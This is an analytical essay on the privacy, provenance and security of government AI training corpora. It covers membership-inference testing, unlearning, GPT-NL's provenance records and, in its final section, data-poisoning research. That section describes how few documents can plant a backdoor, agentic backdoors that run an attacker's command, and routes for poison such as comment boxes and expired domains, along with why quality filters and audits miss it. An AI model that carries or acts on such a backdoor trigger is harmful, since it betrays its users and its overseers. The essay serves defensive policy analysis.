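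Even a perfect attack can miss a small leak. Suppose a checker tests the model trained on the HIV registry, using an attack that wrongly flags one outsider in 1,000. The registry has 1,000 patients, so the checker should expect about one flag even if nothing leaks. Chance alone would produce three or more flags in 8% of such tests and four or more in 1.9%. The usual standard accepts a result only if chance would produce it less than 5% of the time, so the checker needs at least four flags to conclude that the model leaks.

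Suppose the model exposes exactly one patient and the attack is certain to flag that patient. The checker still needs three false flags to reach four, so the chance of noticing the leak is only 8%. The chance is 26% with two exposed patients, 63% with three, and 100% with four.

Larger datasets are harder to check because the checker usually tests only a sample. The number of exposed people in the sample varies by chance, so a leak has to be bigger to show up reliably. For a 95% chance of detecting it, about 0.67% of the people in the dataset must be exposed. The table shows how this percentage changes with sample size, assuming the same false-alarm rate and an attack that identifies every exposed person.

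| People tested | False flags expected | Flags needed | Share exposed for a 95% chance of noticing | The same share of a million people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 4 | 0.67% | 6,700 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 16 | 0.13% | 1,300 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 118 | 0.036% | 360 |

Real attacks miss some of the people they should flag. The share in the first row doubles to 1.35% if the attack catches only half the people it should, and rises to 6.8% if it catches a tenth. The checker also has to estimate the false-alarm rate. If the checker does so by testing the attack on 1,000 outsiders, and the attack flags one, the checker needs seven flags instead of four.

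This is a serious problem for a legal standard that protects every individual, because a checker could test a model properly, find nothing, and still approve it when it exposes several people in every thousand.

One reasonable reply is that a leak this small may be useless to an attacker. If an insurer used the same attack on all million adults in the region, it would flag about 999 people who aren't on the registry and, if the model exposed four patients, about five who are. About 0.5% of the flags would be right. The EDPB seems to accept this kind of reasoning. In one of its examples, it doesn't count it as a failure when someone infers the salaries of a company's employees but gets only one right and can't tell which. Brännvall and colleagues also cite a review that set five conditions for a membership attack to be a real threat and found no attack that met them all.

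The reply is weaker when the attacker already has a suspicion. If the insurer thought there was a 50% chance that a particular man was on the registry, a flag from this attack would raise it to about 83%. Some people can also be at much greater risk than the average. In one study, an attack identified 4% of the records in a dataset at a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, but it identified the most exposed record 99.9% of the time.

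Checkers can measure how sensitive their attacks are by planting invented records, known as canaries, in the training data. If an attack finds only two of 20 invented patients, its failure to find real ones is weak evidence that they are safe. The method is only informative if the real patients at risk resemble the invented ones, so the canaries should be as unusual as the most unusual real patients.

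Other fields already require this kind of evidence. European rules on drug residues in farm animals, for example, let a laboratory use a screening method only after showing that it wrongly clears at most 5% of the samples that break the limit. Brännvall and colleagues want privacy tests to meet a similar standard. Each report would state how large a leak the test could have detected, and the checker would fix the attacks and the pass mark in advance. To be more cautious, the checker could compare the pass mark with the highest leakage consistent with the test, instead of the best estimate. Someone still has to choose the pass mark, and no regulator seems to have done so.

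### Releasing weights or answering questions

A public body that can't show its weights are safe could withhold them and offer a hosted service instead. The EDPB accepts that a model open only to an organisation's employees may need less testing than one anybody can use.

Having the weights helps an attacker less with membership inference than one might expect. The best-established attacks need only the model's outputs, above all its loss on the record being tested. The weights mainly let the attacker calculate that loss exactly, for any record, as often as they like. A hosted service can hide the loss by returning only a label, such as "high risk". Attacks can still succeed with labels alone, but they need more queries. The weights may be more useful for other attacks, and in some cases researchers have reconstructed a significant part of a classifier's training data from its weights.

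An operator can also limit how many questions each user asks, but a determined attacker can open more accounts. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that campaigns to copy its models' abilities had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges. The accounts averaged roughly 670 exchanges each, so a limit of 1,000 per account would have done little to stop the campaigns. Checking users' identities works better, and is much easier for a service with a few hundred approved researchers than for one open to the public.

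NIH already allows hosted services of this kind for genomes. An imputation server fills in the parts of a person's genome that a cheap test didn't measure, by comparing it with a panel of fully sequenced people. Users upload their data and get back the completed version, but not the panel. The server that NIH permits deletes the data after seven days. In a December 2025 draft policy, NIH raises the possibility of letting approved researchers run more of these servers, provided the servers protect the panel from attacks, meet NIH's security standards, and are funded or operated by NIH or another federal agency.

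Hosting a model has drawbacks that publishing its weights avoids. Somebody has to pay for the computers for as long as people depend on the service. Users also have to send their data to the operator, which a hospital may be unable or unwilling to do with patient records. Although the operator can shut the service down, people can keep the answers they have and analyse them later with better methods.

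### When a released model turns out to leak

An agency can correct a mistake in a published table, but it can't undo a disclosure, because people may have kept copies of the old table. The Census Bureau's researchers reconstructed records from the 2010 census tables years after they were published. Published weights are worse in one respect, because the public body doesn't know everything they contain, and researchers may keep finding new ways to extract it.

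Under the draft guidelines, anonymous data can become personal again. The same rule applies to model weights, so a clinic that downloaded a model in good faith could become responsible for strangers' personal data.

A public body can prepare for this by testing against an attacker with more information or computing power than it expects anyone to have. That gives some margin against better-informed attackers, but perhaps none against a new kind of attack. Differential privacy also covers new attacks, so it is most valuable for releases that nobody can take back.

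The same problem arises when a patient asks a public body to erase their data after the body has published a model trained on it. The public body can delete the patient's record and train a new model, but the old one stays in circulation unless it was only hosted and never available to download.

The certain way to remove one person's influence from a model is to retrain it without their record. Training the model in separate parts reduces the computation this takes. If there are 20 parts, each trained on a twentieth of the patients, a single removal request means retraining one part, which takes about 5% of the computation of full retraining. Twenty requests at once would affect about 13 parts on average, so the saving shrinks quickly. Splitting the data also makes the model less accurate on complex tasks.

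Other methods, known as approximate unlearning, adjust the existing weights so that the model behaves as if it had never trained on the record. They take less computation, but it is hard to tell whether they have worked. Suppose the operator checks with an attack that normally catches 10% of members. Failing to flag the patient afterwards means very little, because the attack would have missed 90% of members even if the operator had done nothing. A 2025 study that Brännvall and colleagues cite found that the usual tests overestimate how well unlearning protects people, because an attacker who tailors the attack to each record does considerably better. With two recent methods, leakage also increased for more than half of the remaining records.

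Full retraining can expose other people as well. In a 2022 experiment, researchers removed the tenth of the records most vulnerable to a membership attack and trained new models from scratch. Some records that had been safe became vulnerable. The researchers attributed this to other records becoming the unusual ones once the most unusual had gone. An operator could save money by retraining once a year to remove everyone who had requested erasure since the last version, but it would have to test every new version as thoroughly as the first.

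## What can provenance records prove?

To retrain a model without one person's records, an operator has to know which documents mention that person, whether the corpus contains other copies of those documents, and which version of the corpus the model was trained on. A provenance record should contain this information. It documents where data came from, under what rights, and what people have done to them since. Statistical agencies have kept records like this for decades, and AI developers have more recently invented their own.

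### What agencies record

Readers need a definition of unemployment to interpret an unemployment rate. Most countries follow the International Labour Organization, which counts people as unemployed if they have no work, have looked for work in the past four weeks and could start within two weeks. A statistical agency records that definition, the wording of its questions, how interviewers chose households and how many households refused to answer. It also records how staff filled in missing answers, when they revised the figures and what errors they know about.

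Agencies have standards for most of this. The Data Documentation Initiative (DDI) is a format for describing microdata one variable at a time. A DDI file might record that 99 in the column for number of children means the parent refused to answer. Without it, a developer could train a model on data that treats those parents as having 99 children. Statistical Data and Metadata eXchange (SDMX) is a format for sending tables between agencies and bodies such as the International Monetary Fund. Its shared code lists let senders use the same code for the same country, unit or age group.

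The Generic Statistical Business Process Model (GSBPM) describes the work that produces a statistic. It has eight phases, from specifying what users need to evaluating the result, and agencies use them as common headings for documenting each step. European quality reports describe the resulting statistic's accuracy, timeliness, comparability between countries and similar qualities, with figures for sampling error and non-response where the agency can calculate them.

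### Documents written for AI data

Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets in 2018, modelled on the sheets that come with electronic components. The people who built a dataset answer a long list of questions in ordinary prose, such as why they built it, whether the people in it consented, and which uses they would advise against. Croissant, which the industry consortium MLCommons launched in 2024, is a format that software can read. A Croissant file lists a dataset's files, the fields in each and the licence, so a program can load the data without anyone writing new code.

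The EU's AI Act requires companies that put general-purpose models on the market to publish a summary of their training content. Under the European Commission's July 2025 template, companies name the large public datasets they used and, for text they collected from the web themselves, list the top 10% of internet domains by volume. A newspaper may therefore find out that a company used its website, but not which articles.

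The UK government's *Guidelines and best practices for making government datasets ready for AI* (2026) advise public bodies to supply each dataset with its provenance, version history, known biases, licence and the lawful basis for using it. They also include a checklist that teams building AI systems use to assess whether they know they are allowed to train on the data, can trace each extracted fragment back to a source file, and can reconstruct their training datasets exactly. Exact reconstruction is demanding because it requires the original files, the software that processed them and every setting. The guidelines don't require anyone outside the team to check its answers.

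The AI documents cover rights and uses better than the statistical ones do. A statistical agency rarely has to look up a licence for its own survey, because the law under which it collected the data already determines who may use them. It has also never needed to warn readers about insulting language in a census table.

The AI documents are weaker on measurement. A datasheet can mention that scanning introduced errors, but a statistician would want a quality report to give the error rate. Some of the gap is unavoidable. An agency can calculate sampling error because it knows which population it sampled from, but nobody can list all Dutch text.

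AI developers also lack common vocabularies. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Rosas Hinostroza and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2-trillion-token collection that records a licence for each document, so developers can select only the licences they want. But its ten most common labels include "CC-By" (288 billion tokens), "CC-BY-4.0" (2 billion) and "Open license" (10 billion). A developer who selects the first label misses documents with the second, and has to investigate what the third means. Shared code lists like those in SDMX would prevent this.

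### GPT-NL, from source to approval

The Dutch GPT-NL corpus, which the Ministry of Economic Affairs paid for, is a useful case because its builders have published their rules and much of the data. About three-quarters of the Dutch text in the public corpus comes from public bodies, including the courts and archives.

| Source of Dutch text | Billion tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Local council papers | 14.1 | 39% |
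| Other government and parliamentary documents | 6.8 | 19% |
| National library and archives | 4.1 | 11% |
| Court rulings | 2.3 | 6% |
| Video transcripts translated by software | 6.2 | 17% |
| Sentences generated from a database | 1.3 | 4% |
| Everything else | 1.6 | 4% |

The builders first filtered text by copyright status. Because they assumed that a model might be a derivative work of its training text, they ruled out Creative Commons licences that forbid derivatives. They ruled out non-commercial licences because they wanted companies to be able to use the model. They also ruled out "share-alike" licences, which might have obliged them to release the model on the same terms, and this excluded Wikipedia. That left public domain text and text under the two most permissive licences, CC-0 and CC-BY.

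It was hard to find such text on the web. Software can detect a Creative Commons licence on a page and note where it appears. The location helps because a link in the middle of a paragraph may just belong to an article about copyright. But a licence in the footer can mislead too. Van Oort and colleagues give the example of a footer licence that covers only the website's icons. Software would detect that licence, but only someone who reads the sentence can tell that it doesn't apply to the text.

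The builders wanted no mistakes of this kind. They dropped websites whose licences they had ruled out, and pages whose licence wasn't in the header or footer. They then checked the remaining sites with more than 250,000 words by hand and discarded the smaller ones. This reduced 2.76 billion tokens of Dutch to 37 million words, or about 1.5%. Since each site in the final set had more than 250,000 words, the set probably covers at most about 150 websites. Some of the discarded text was duplicated or had the wrong licence, but some was probably free to use and came from sites too small to qualify for a manual check. The builders published the unfiltered set separately, so others can check more of it.

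The shortage of permissive text also helps explain why machines produced a fifth of the corpus. The builders allowed software to rework material from a known, lawful source, but they did not let a model write new text from its own knowledge, because nobody could trace where the facts in that text came from. They translated English and Spanish YouTube transcripts into Dutch. To make up for the loss of Wikipedia, they used scripts to turn facts from Wikidata, a free database, into Dutch sentences. Microsoft's Phi-4 model then rephrased those sentences. They left out people who have no Wikipedia page.

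This rule makes the facts easy to trace, but the wording less so. Phi-4 and the translation model learned to write from training data chosen by other developers. The translation model's data came mainly from web crawls, which the GPT-NL team had declined to include wholesale. Van Oort and colleagues consider the risk of leakage from these models limited, and they're probably right for translations and short factual sentences.

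Software then scored a sample of each collection for five languages and on 11 simple measures, such as the number of repeated lines. Staff read examples near the cutoff for discarding text and adjusted the settings for that collection. For example, a language filter may score a dialect as less Dutch than the standard language and, with default settings, remove it from the corpus. After staff had settled on the filters, software applied them to the whole collection, then removed personal data, harmful language and duplicates.

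In the last step, a risk analysis, staff could still reject a collection. Otherwise they assigned it a risk level and published it, and the training team generally repeats high-risk collections less often. The builders kept some archive collections for their historical value even though they contain a lot of harmful content. Another developer might reasonably decide differently, and the published risk notes make that easier.

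The licensed text that GPT-NL's builders keep private adds about 25 billion Dutch tokens from news publishers and other partners, roughly 41% of the model's Dutch text. TNO's *Large dataset news organizations for Dutch AI language model GPT-NL* (2025) describes articles from more than 30 national and regional titles. The public gets only metadata about these collections.

GPT-NL publishes a fairly detailed entry for each collection, public or private, with its origin, licence, approximate dates and processing, a quality rating, and notes on personal data and offensive language. Some entries are unfinished. The one for the Dutch Language Institute includes an estimate that 75% of the text dates from 1950 to 2000. It lists one part as unclear but presumably from books, with a question mark, and for another it has only a reference to the "next tab", presumably because someone copied it from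 a spreadsheet. Admitting such gaps is more useful than leaving fields blank. But outsiders can't check the entries for private collections against the text itself.

### Showing that a file hasn't changed

A cryptographic hash is a short code that software calculates from a file. The common SHA-256 method produces a 32-byte code whether the file is a letter or a whole archive. Changing one comma produces a completely different code, and the method's designers intended that no one could feasibly find a second file with the same code. If a court publishes the hash of a ruling, anyone with a copy can calculate the copy's hash and compare the two to check whether the copy is identical.

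Hashes for all 517 million documents in Common Corpus would take up about 16.5 gigabytes. A publisher can reduce them to a single hash by joining them in pairs, hashing each pair, and repeating until one is left. That final 32-byte hash changes if anyone alters any document. To show that one ruling belongs to the corpus, the publisher then needs to supply only 29 hashes, less than a kilobyte. However, hashes detect only exact copies, so a ruling saved with different line breaks gets a new hash and looks like a new document.

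A hash doesn't show who approved a file, so curators add a digital signature. They create it with a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and other American, British, Australian and New Zealand agencies, recommends signing the original data and having each person who changes them sign the new version. The changes go into an append-only ledger, a log that people can add to but not edit. If someone corrects a badly scanned letter, the correction becomes a new entry. Before each training run, the developer checks the database's certificate and, if the check fails, stops the run and audits the whole database.

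Hashes are particularly useful when a corpus is a list of links, because whoever controls a website can replace the file behind a link. The agencies recommend that curators publish a hash for each item and that developers discard any download that doesn't match. This check doesn't work for a new web crawl, because there is no earlier, trusted copy to compare with.

The GPT-NL builders follow some of this advice. *Data Curation Pipeline* (De Oliveira Filho, Roncea et al., 2025) describes hash checks after each transfer and version control for all the software. But the team discards the logs of extractions that finish without errors, and it keeps partners' raw files only for a limited time. Both decisions are reasonable, since the logs contain little beyond error messages and newspapers don't want copies of their archives left in storage. Once a raw file is deleted, though, nobody can rerun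 the process from the beginning, and the hash identifies a file the team no longer has. This makes the British test of exact reconstruction hard to meet for licensed text.

Detailed records can also expose people. In the pipeline's design, each document's record has fields for the names the software processed and for their replacements. Publishing those fields with the text would reveal the names the software had removed.

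Even hashes can reveal private facts if the original is short. Suppose a registry publishes the hash of each patient's nine-digit number. There are only a billion such numbers, and a single graphics processor can hash them all in about a second and see which match. The registry can prevent this by adding a long, secret random number to each record before hashing it, but then outsiders can't check the hashes without the registry's help.

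### What a perfect record leaves open

Suppose a councillor falsely accuses a builder of bribery. The clerk records the remark accurately, the council approves and publishes the minutes, and a national corpus includes them with the right source, licence and hash. The provenance record is correct even though the accusation is false. If the councillor withdraws the accusation a month later, the retraction appears in a different document, and a model may not learn to connect the two.

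The security agencies acknowledge in their advice that content credentials, which are signed metadata about a file's origin and edits, can't by themselves establish whether the content is true. They can help a reader judge, since most people would trust a court's summary of a case more than an anonymous post. That only works if the source information stays with the text, and ordinary pretraining usually discards most of that information.

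A file can be authentic but out of date. The Stack's *Why AI agents are ignoring government data* describes a Home Office crime dataset on data.gov.uk that nobody had updated since 2018, although a newer version existed elsewhere. A hash would confirm that the old file was intact, but not that it was current. Statistical agencies address this by linking each revision to the figures it replaces. The UK's National Archives does something similar with legal data, since the wording of a section of an act may change over the years. According to Digital Watch's *UK project tests how legal data can support AI use in government*, officials found those data already close to ready for AI use. Few other public bodies maintain their documents that carefully.

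Records are also limited evidence of lawful use. Someone who doesn't own a video can upload it under an open licence, and the metadata will show the licence but not the infringement. Documented consent may not cover later uses either. The Dutch Language Institute's collection includes annotations of private conversations and telephone calls that researchers recorded between 1999 and 2003. According to GPT-NL's metadata, the speakers knew the data would be distributed for research and development. Most corpora have poorer documentation than this, but hardly anyone in 1999 could have pictured a commercial language model, and the record can't establish whether the speakers would have agreed to their data being used for one.

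Good records don't make data harmless either. A colonial official's letter may be authentic and out of copyright but still full of racism. Whether to train on it depends on the model's purpose, which is why the GPT-NL builders kept a separate risk analysis after all the source and licence checks.

### Withdrawing documents

A corpus may lose documents, for example when a court withdraws a ruling that names a child or a publisher proves that it owns a book. Langlais and colleagues list several cases of removal in AI. The curators of LAION, a large image dataset, took it down in 2023 after researchers found child abuse images in it, and released it again in 2024 without the suspected abuse images. The developer of GEITje, a Dutch language model, took it down after complaints about its training text. Langlais and colleagues object that sudden removals make earlier research impossible to repeat.

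When a statistical agency revises its estimate of economic growth, it can leave the old figure online, marked as superseded, so that researchers can see what was known at the time. But a public body that has published a child's name by mistake has to take it down, because marking it as an error would leave the name visible.

A sensible compromise is to publish numbered versions of the corpus and, when a document is removed, keep an entry with its identifier, the date and the reason, but no text. Developers with an older version can then find the document and delete it. Nobody can force them to, which is a good reason to record who downloads a sensitive corpus, even if access is free.

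Curators can easily withdraw a document incompletely. The GPT-NL builders removed duplicates within collections but not between them, so the same council document may appear in up to three collections. Deleting one copy would leave the others, and comparing hashes would reveal them only if the text matched exactly. Software that stores every version of a corpus also keeps the deleted text until someone purges the history. The security agencies' append-only ledger has this drawback, and their guidance accepts that curators may sometimes need to delete old material. Curators could avoid the problem by keeping the text outside the ledger and recording only salted hashes in it.

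### Was the model trained on the documented corpus?

Suppose a ministry publishes a corpus and a model, and promises that it trained the model only on that corpus. Outsiders can use hashes to confirm that they have the same corpus as the ministry, but not to find out what data the model was trained on.

The most direct check is to retrain the model on the same data in the same order, with the same code and random numbers. Few outsiders can afford this. Tiny rounding differences between computers can also give a faithful repeat slightly different weights, so the checker has to decide how much difference to accept.

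Spot checks take less computing than rerunning all of the training. In 2023 Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed methods for verifying training data in which the developer keeps a record of the training run for an inspector to test. Suppose the developer saves the weights at 1,000 evenly spaced points and commits in advance, with hashes, to the data used between them. An inspector picks 20 stretches at random, reruns them, and compares the results with the saved weights. This takes about 2% of the original computing. If the developer had secretly used other data in 50 stretches, the inspector would have just under a 65% chance of picking at least one of them. If only one stretch were affected, the chance would be 2%.

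An inspector could do this inside a trusted research environment, so the method might suit licensed newspapers or health records that the public can't see. The developer has to cooperate by saving records from the first day of training, because nobody can create honest ones afterwards.

Outsiders who get no cooperation can use membership inference to look for traces of documents in the model. It gives only weak evidence about any one document in a large model, but the evidence from many documents adds up. Hayes and colleagues found an AUC of 0.553 for their largest model. At that AUC, if the scores follow bell curves, comparing about 500 articles from a newspaper's archive with 500 similar articles that the model can't have seen would typically give a difference of three standard errors, which chance would rarely produce. A publisher might therefore be able to show that a developer had used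 its archive without permission. It would need comparable unseen articles and enough computing power for an attack that originally used 128 reference models.

Such a test can reveal an undisclosed source only if someone thinks to look for it. Publishing everything makes other checks possible. In December 2026 the European consortium OpenEuroLLM came fairly close to doing so with its model Prelude 9B. WATTBA's *Europees open AI-model Prelude laat iedereen zien hoe het is gemaakt* (2026) reports that it released the weights, training code, logs and a large part of the training data. Researchers can investigate far more of how this model learned than with most others, but they can't inspect the data that remains private. Even with a complete release, a small addition would be hard to rule out. Ten million undeclared tokens would be 0.0005% of a corpus the size of Common Corpus, and a spot check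 would probably miss them.

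## Would quality checks catch poisoned data?

An attacker may need far fewer than ten million tokens to poison a model. The most troublesome kind of poisoning gives the model a backdoor, which is unwanted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. Because the model otherwise behaves normally, its builders may not notice the backdoor. Statistical agencies have long experience of finding bad data, so a government would try their methods first.

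### How agencies find mistakes

Suppose a bakery reports a turnover of £400,000, costs of £310,000 and a profit of £900,000. Profit should equal turnover minus costs, so at least one figure is wrong. Statisticians call rules like this edits. De Waal, Pannekoek and Scholtus (2011), in *The editing of statistical data*, distinguish hard edits, which every valid record must satisfy, from soft edits, which only mark a value as unlikely. Some edits check a single value, such as whether an industry code exists. Others compare values. For example, a hard edit rejects a record of a married 14-year-old, and a soft edit flags a firm whose turnover per employee is more than ten times last year's.

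A failed edit doesn't show which value is wrong. Agencies usually assume that as few values as possible are wrong, so they use software to find the smallest set of changes that would satisfy every rule. If the bakery also listed wages and other costs that add up to its stated total of £310,000, changing that total would break the rule that costs must add up, so the mistake is probably in the turnover or the profit. The agency may be able to tell which from last year's return.

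The agency then replaces the wrong value with an estimate, as it does for missing values. This is called imputation. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) gives an example from its Annual Business Survey. A firm had a turnover of £48,000 last year but hasn't reported this year's. Among five similar firms, the median ratio of this year's turnover to last year's is 1.093, so the ONS would enter about £52,500.

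Checking every odd value by hand would take too long, since the survey covers about 62,000 businesses in Great Britain alone. The ONS therefore gives each value a score:

score = suspicion × impact × importance

Suspicion runs from 0 to 1 and depends on how far the value is from what the ONS expected. Impact measures how much the published estimate would change if the value were wrong, and importance is higher for main variables such as turnover. Suppose an industry has a total turnover of £2 billion. A small firm reports £900,000 when the ONS expected £300,000, so its suspicion is 0.8. A large firm reports £330 million instead of £300 million, and its suspicion is 0.2. The small firm's figure could change the total by 0.03% and the large firm's by 1.5%. If importance is equal, the large firm scores 12.5 times as high, although its figure is less suspicious. Staff check the responses with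 the highest scores, and those below a threshold pass unless they contain something impossible.

Near the end, agencies look at the data as a whole, comparing the new totals with earlier ones and checking for outliers, which are values far from all the others.

### Why an attacker could pass these checks

These methods assume that bad data are mistakes. Statistics Netherlands lists causes such as a typist reading a 1 as a 7 and faults in the processing software. Agencies know that some people also lie to them, but a firm that conceals half its sales can't distort the industry's total by more than the amount it hides.

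An attacker who knows the edits can write records that satisfy them. The assumption that few values are wrong also fails if someone changes several values together so that they still agree. Edits are still worth applying to scientific measurements and accounts, where the numbers must obey many rules at once and a careless forger would probably break one.

Text has far fewer rules to check against. The filters for the Dutch GPT-NL corpus check properties such as language and repeated lines, and a poisoned document in fluent Dutch could pass them all. Imputation doesn't help either, because a suspicious paragraph can't be replaced with a median the way a suspicious number can.

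Scoring by impact fails for a more basic reason. If 250 documents in a corpus of 100 million are poisoned, and each is ten times the average length, they raise the average length by 0.002%. No sensible threshold would stop them. That would be fine if the corpus were used only to calculate a statistic, because an error that small does no harm. But a backdoor does harm when someone uses its trigger, however little the poison changes the corpus's averages.

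Looking for outliers can even make matters worse. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) tested filters based on perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict, on 300 snippets of genuine user comments and 300 that had poisoned text added. The poisoned snippets were more fluent, so a filter that removed high-perplexity text would have discarded genuine comments and kept the poison. The test used snippets that AI research tools retrieve from the web, and the result may not hold for training data. But council papers and old letters are full of clumsy writing, so a curator who filters for fluency might also discard genuine documents and keep poisoned ones.

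### How few documents it takes

Researchers used to measure poisoned data as a share of the corpus, which made large models look safe. If an attack required poisoning 0.1% of a corpus of 100 million documents, the attacker would have to plant 100,000 of them.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how many poisoned documents an attack needs. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and gave the larger ones proportionally more text. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents came to about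 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest models' training data.

In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered most. When Souly and colleagues increased the harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000, the attack worked about as well as before. One plausible reason is that clean text hardly ever contains the trigger, so training on it does little to undo the poison's effect. Larger models also tend to learn from fewer examples.

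The result covers only a simple behaviour, producing gibberish, and a more complicated one might take more poisoned documents. In a separate experiment, continued training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive the fine-tuning that turns a raw model into an assistant.

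Backdoors can work in somewhat larger models too. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied language-switching backdoors planted during the pretraining of models with up to 24 billion weights. They didn't test how few poisoned documents are enough, but they found that the parts of the model that process the trigger overlap substantially with the parts that normally determine the output language. A checker therefore can't expect to find a backdoor in a separate part of the model.

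An attack may need more than 250 poisoned documents. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues planted a more dangerous behaviour, in which an AI agent would run an attacker's command on its user's computer. With 2,500 poisoned documents, the trigger worked at least once in 32 attempts on only 1.4% of test prompts, in a single training run. When poisoned data made up 0.1% of the corpus, the rate was 10.5% for the same trigger and 92.7% for another kind of trigger.

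Some kinds of harm depend more on the share of the data that is poisoned than on the number of poisoned documents. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) found that the damage random corruption does to a model's general quality grows roughly as a power of the poisoned share. If the exponent were one half, cutting that share to a hundredth would cut the damage to a tenth. Their theory doesn't cover backdoors, but it is a reason to limit low-quality data even when nobody is attacking.

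### What a random audit would find

The obvious response is to have people read some of the documents. Suppose a corpus has 100 million documents and 250 of them are poisoned, which is 0.00025%. An audit of 10,000 randomly chosen documents has a chance of about

1 − (1 − 10,000/100,000,000)²⁵⁰ ≈ 2.5%

of including even one. For a 95% chance, reviewers would have to read about 1.2 million. At two minutes each, that is 40,000 hours, or roughly 23 people working full-time for a year.

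This assumes that reviewers recognise every poisoned document they read. They might well spot a page of gibberish but miss a sensible-looking paragraph with an odd phrase in it. The last column of the table shows the result if they recognise one poisoned document in ten.

| Documents read | Hours needed | Chance of finding any poison if reviewers always recognise it | Chance if they recognise one in ten |
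|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 330 | 2.5% | 0.25% |
| 100,000 | 3,300 | 22% | 2.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 33,000 | 92% | 22% |
| 1,200,000 | 40,000 | 95% | 26% |

Finding one poisoned document leaves up to 249 others. Reviewers working at random would have to read about 60 million documents to reduce the number from 250 to 100, which was too few for the attack to work in Souly and colleagues' experiment. In practice, they would stop reading after the first discovery and search for similar text or for other documents from the same source. They can search by source only if the corpus records its sources.

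Small collections are much easier to audit. If 250 of the 10,000 examples in a fine-tuning set are poisoned, a random sample of 120 has a 95% chance of including at least one, and a ministry could read the whole set. But even a full reading may miss poisoned examples. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) planted hidden preferences through fine-tuning examples that looked harmless. None of the 11 data-level defences they tested reliably stopped the attack, including some designed with full knowledge of how it worked. In their experiments, the effect depended on the share of poisoned examples, so a large amount of trustworthy data would have weakened it.

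### From a comment box to a training corpus

A document planted on the web won't necessarily reach a model. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often text posted in public comment sections would get into training data in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They looked at 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, and found comments on 3.4% of them. They then simulated the attack by replacing existing comments in their own copies of pages.

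About 71.9% of the planted comments survived when software extracted the text from the pages. The pages then went through three ordinary filters. Simple rules on things like length and repetition passed 28.8% of them, a check for English passed 40.4% of those, and a quality filter passed 47.1% of the remainder. After these losses, a planted comment could reach the training data on about 0.13% of web pages, twice the share of documents that Wikipedia contributes to the same training corpus.

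Most of the protection came from filters that did not target poison. They passed 7.2% of pages with genuine comments and 5.5% of pages with planted ones, so they mostly removed the kinds of page that have comments, whether or not the comments were planted.

Graf and colleagues combine their estimate with the figure of 250 documents and conclude that an attack would be practical. That conclusion seems premature. The poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, while the planted comments averaged fewer than 40 words on pages that were mostly about something else. Perhaps 250 short comments would be enough, but neither study shows this. The 0.13% figure also comes from a single set of filters, and Graf and colleagues did not post their comments on real websites, where moderators and spam filters would remove some of them.

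They separately tested the effect on models, using poison that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. With poison at 0.1% of the training tokens, a model with 1.3 billion weights preferred the favoured company 71.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. Instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on examples of requests and good answers, reduced this 19-point gap to 2.6 points. In the smallest model, with 65 million weights, it reduced an 18.6-point gap to 7.4 points. Encouragingly, tuning removed more of the bias from the larger model.

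Hu and colleagues found the opposite pattern for their agents. After fine-tuning on clean data, the trigger that reached 92.7% in a model with 4 billion weights reached only 13.1% in one with 600 million. The results may differ because the poison taught the models different things. Instruction tuning trains a model on many ordinary questions, which might correct a bias in its ordinary answers, but it rarely includes anything like a trigger. Either way, a government can't rely on later training to undo the effects of a poisoned corpus.

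### Ways into a curated corpus

No study seems to have tested poisoning on a government-curated corpus, so this section's conclusions are inferences from how governments build these corpora and from experiments on other data.

Leaving out the open web keeps out poisoned text posted in comment boxes, but the public also writes much of what governments publish. Council papers, GPT-NL's largest source of Dutch text, often include residents' letters, objections and petitions alongside the minutes written by clerks. A clerk might notice a strange letter, but it isn't a clerk's job to look for triggers, and no clerk sees the letters sent to all the other councils. Consultations have the same weakness, and so would the Department of Energy's call for outside contributions to Genesis-Science-1 if the contributions included data.

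GPT-NL also includes translated YouTube transcripts, and anyone can upload a video. Translation may offer some protection. When Graf and colleagues had a model rewrite poisoned text, the rewriting removed strange strings of characters but kept about two-thirds of the planted claims. A translation model might do the same, which would make it a better defence against strange trigger strings than against propaganda. Anyone can also contribute to projects that ask volunteers to record and transcribe speech. These projects can have a second volunteer check each recording, but this fails if one person controls both accounts.

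An attacker could also replace a file on an official website. Intruders who can copy government records, as in the American personnel theft, may be able to change them too. Sometimes an attacker doesn't need to break in. Researchers cited by Graf and colleagues showed that an attacker could buy expired web addresses that public datasets still listed, and so control what later users of those datasets downloaded. If any of the addresses behind the National Data Library's broken links are for sale, a buyer could put a new file there. Removing dead links, as the library's team has done, therefore improves security as well as convenience. A published hash would let users detect a swapped file.

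Contractors and insiders could poison the data without such tricks. Souly and colleagues note that AI developers often get fine-tuning examples from outside contractors, whom an adversary might infiltrate, though researchers have studied this less than poisoning through the web. A ministry that hires a company to write 10,000 questions and answers is relying on that company's staff, and perhaps on a model that the staff use to save time. An engineer inside the programme could add documents after all the source checks. Statistical agencies vet their staff and log what they do, which helps, but those controls mainly prevent people from taking data out, and preventing poisoning requires controlling what they add.

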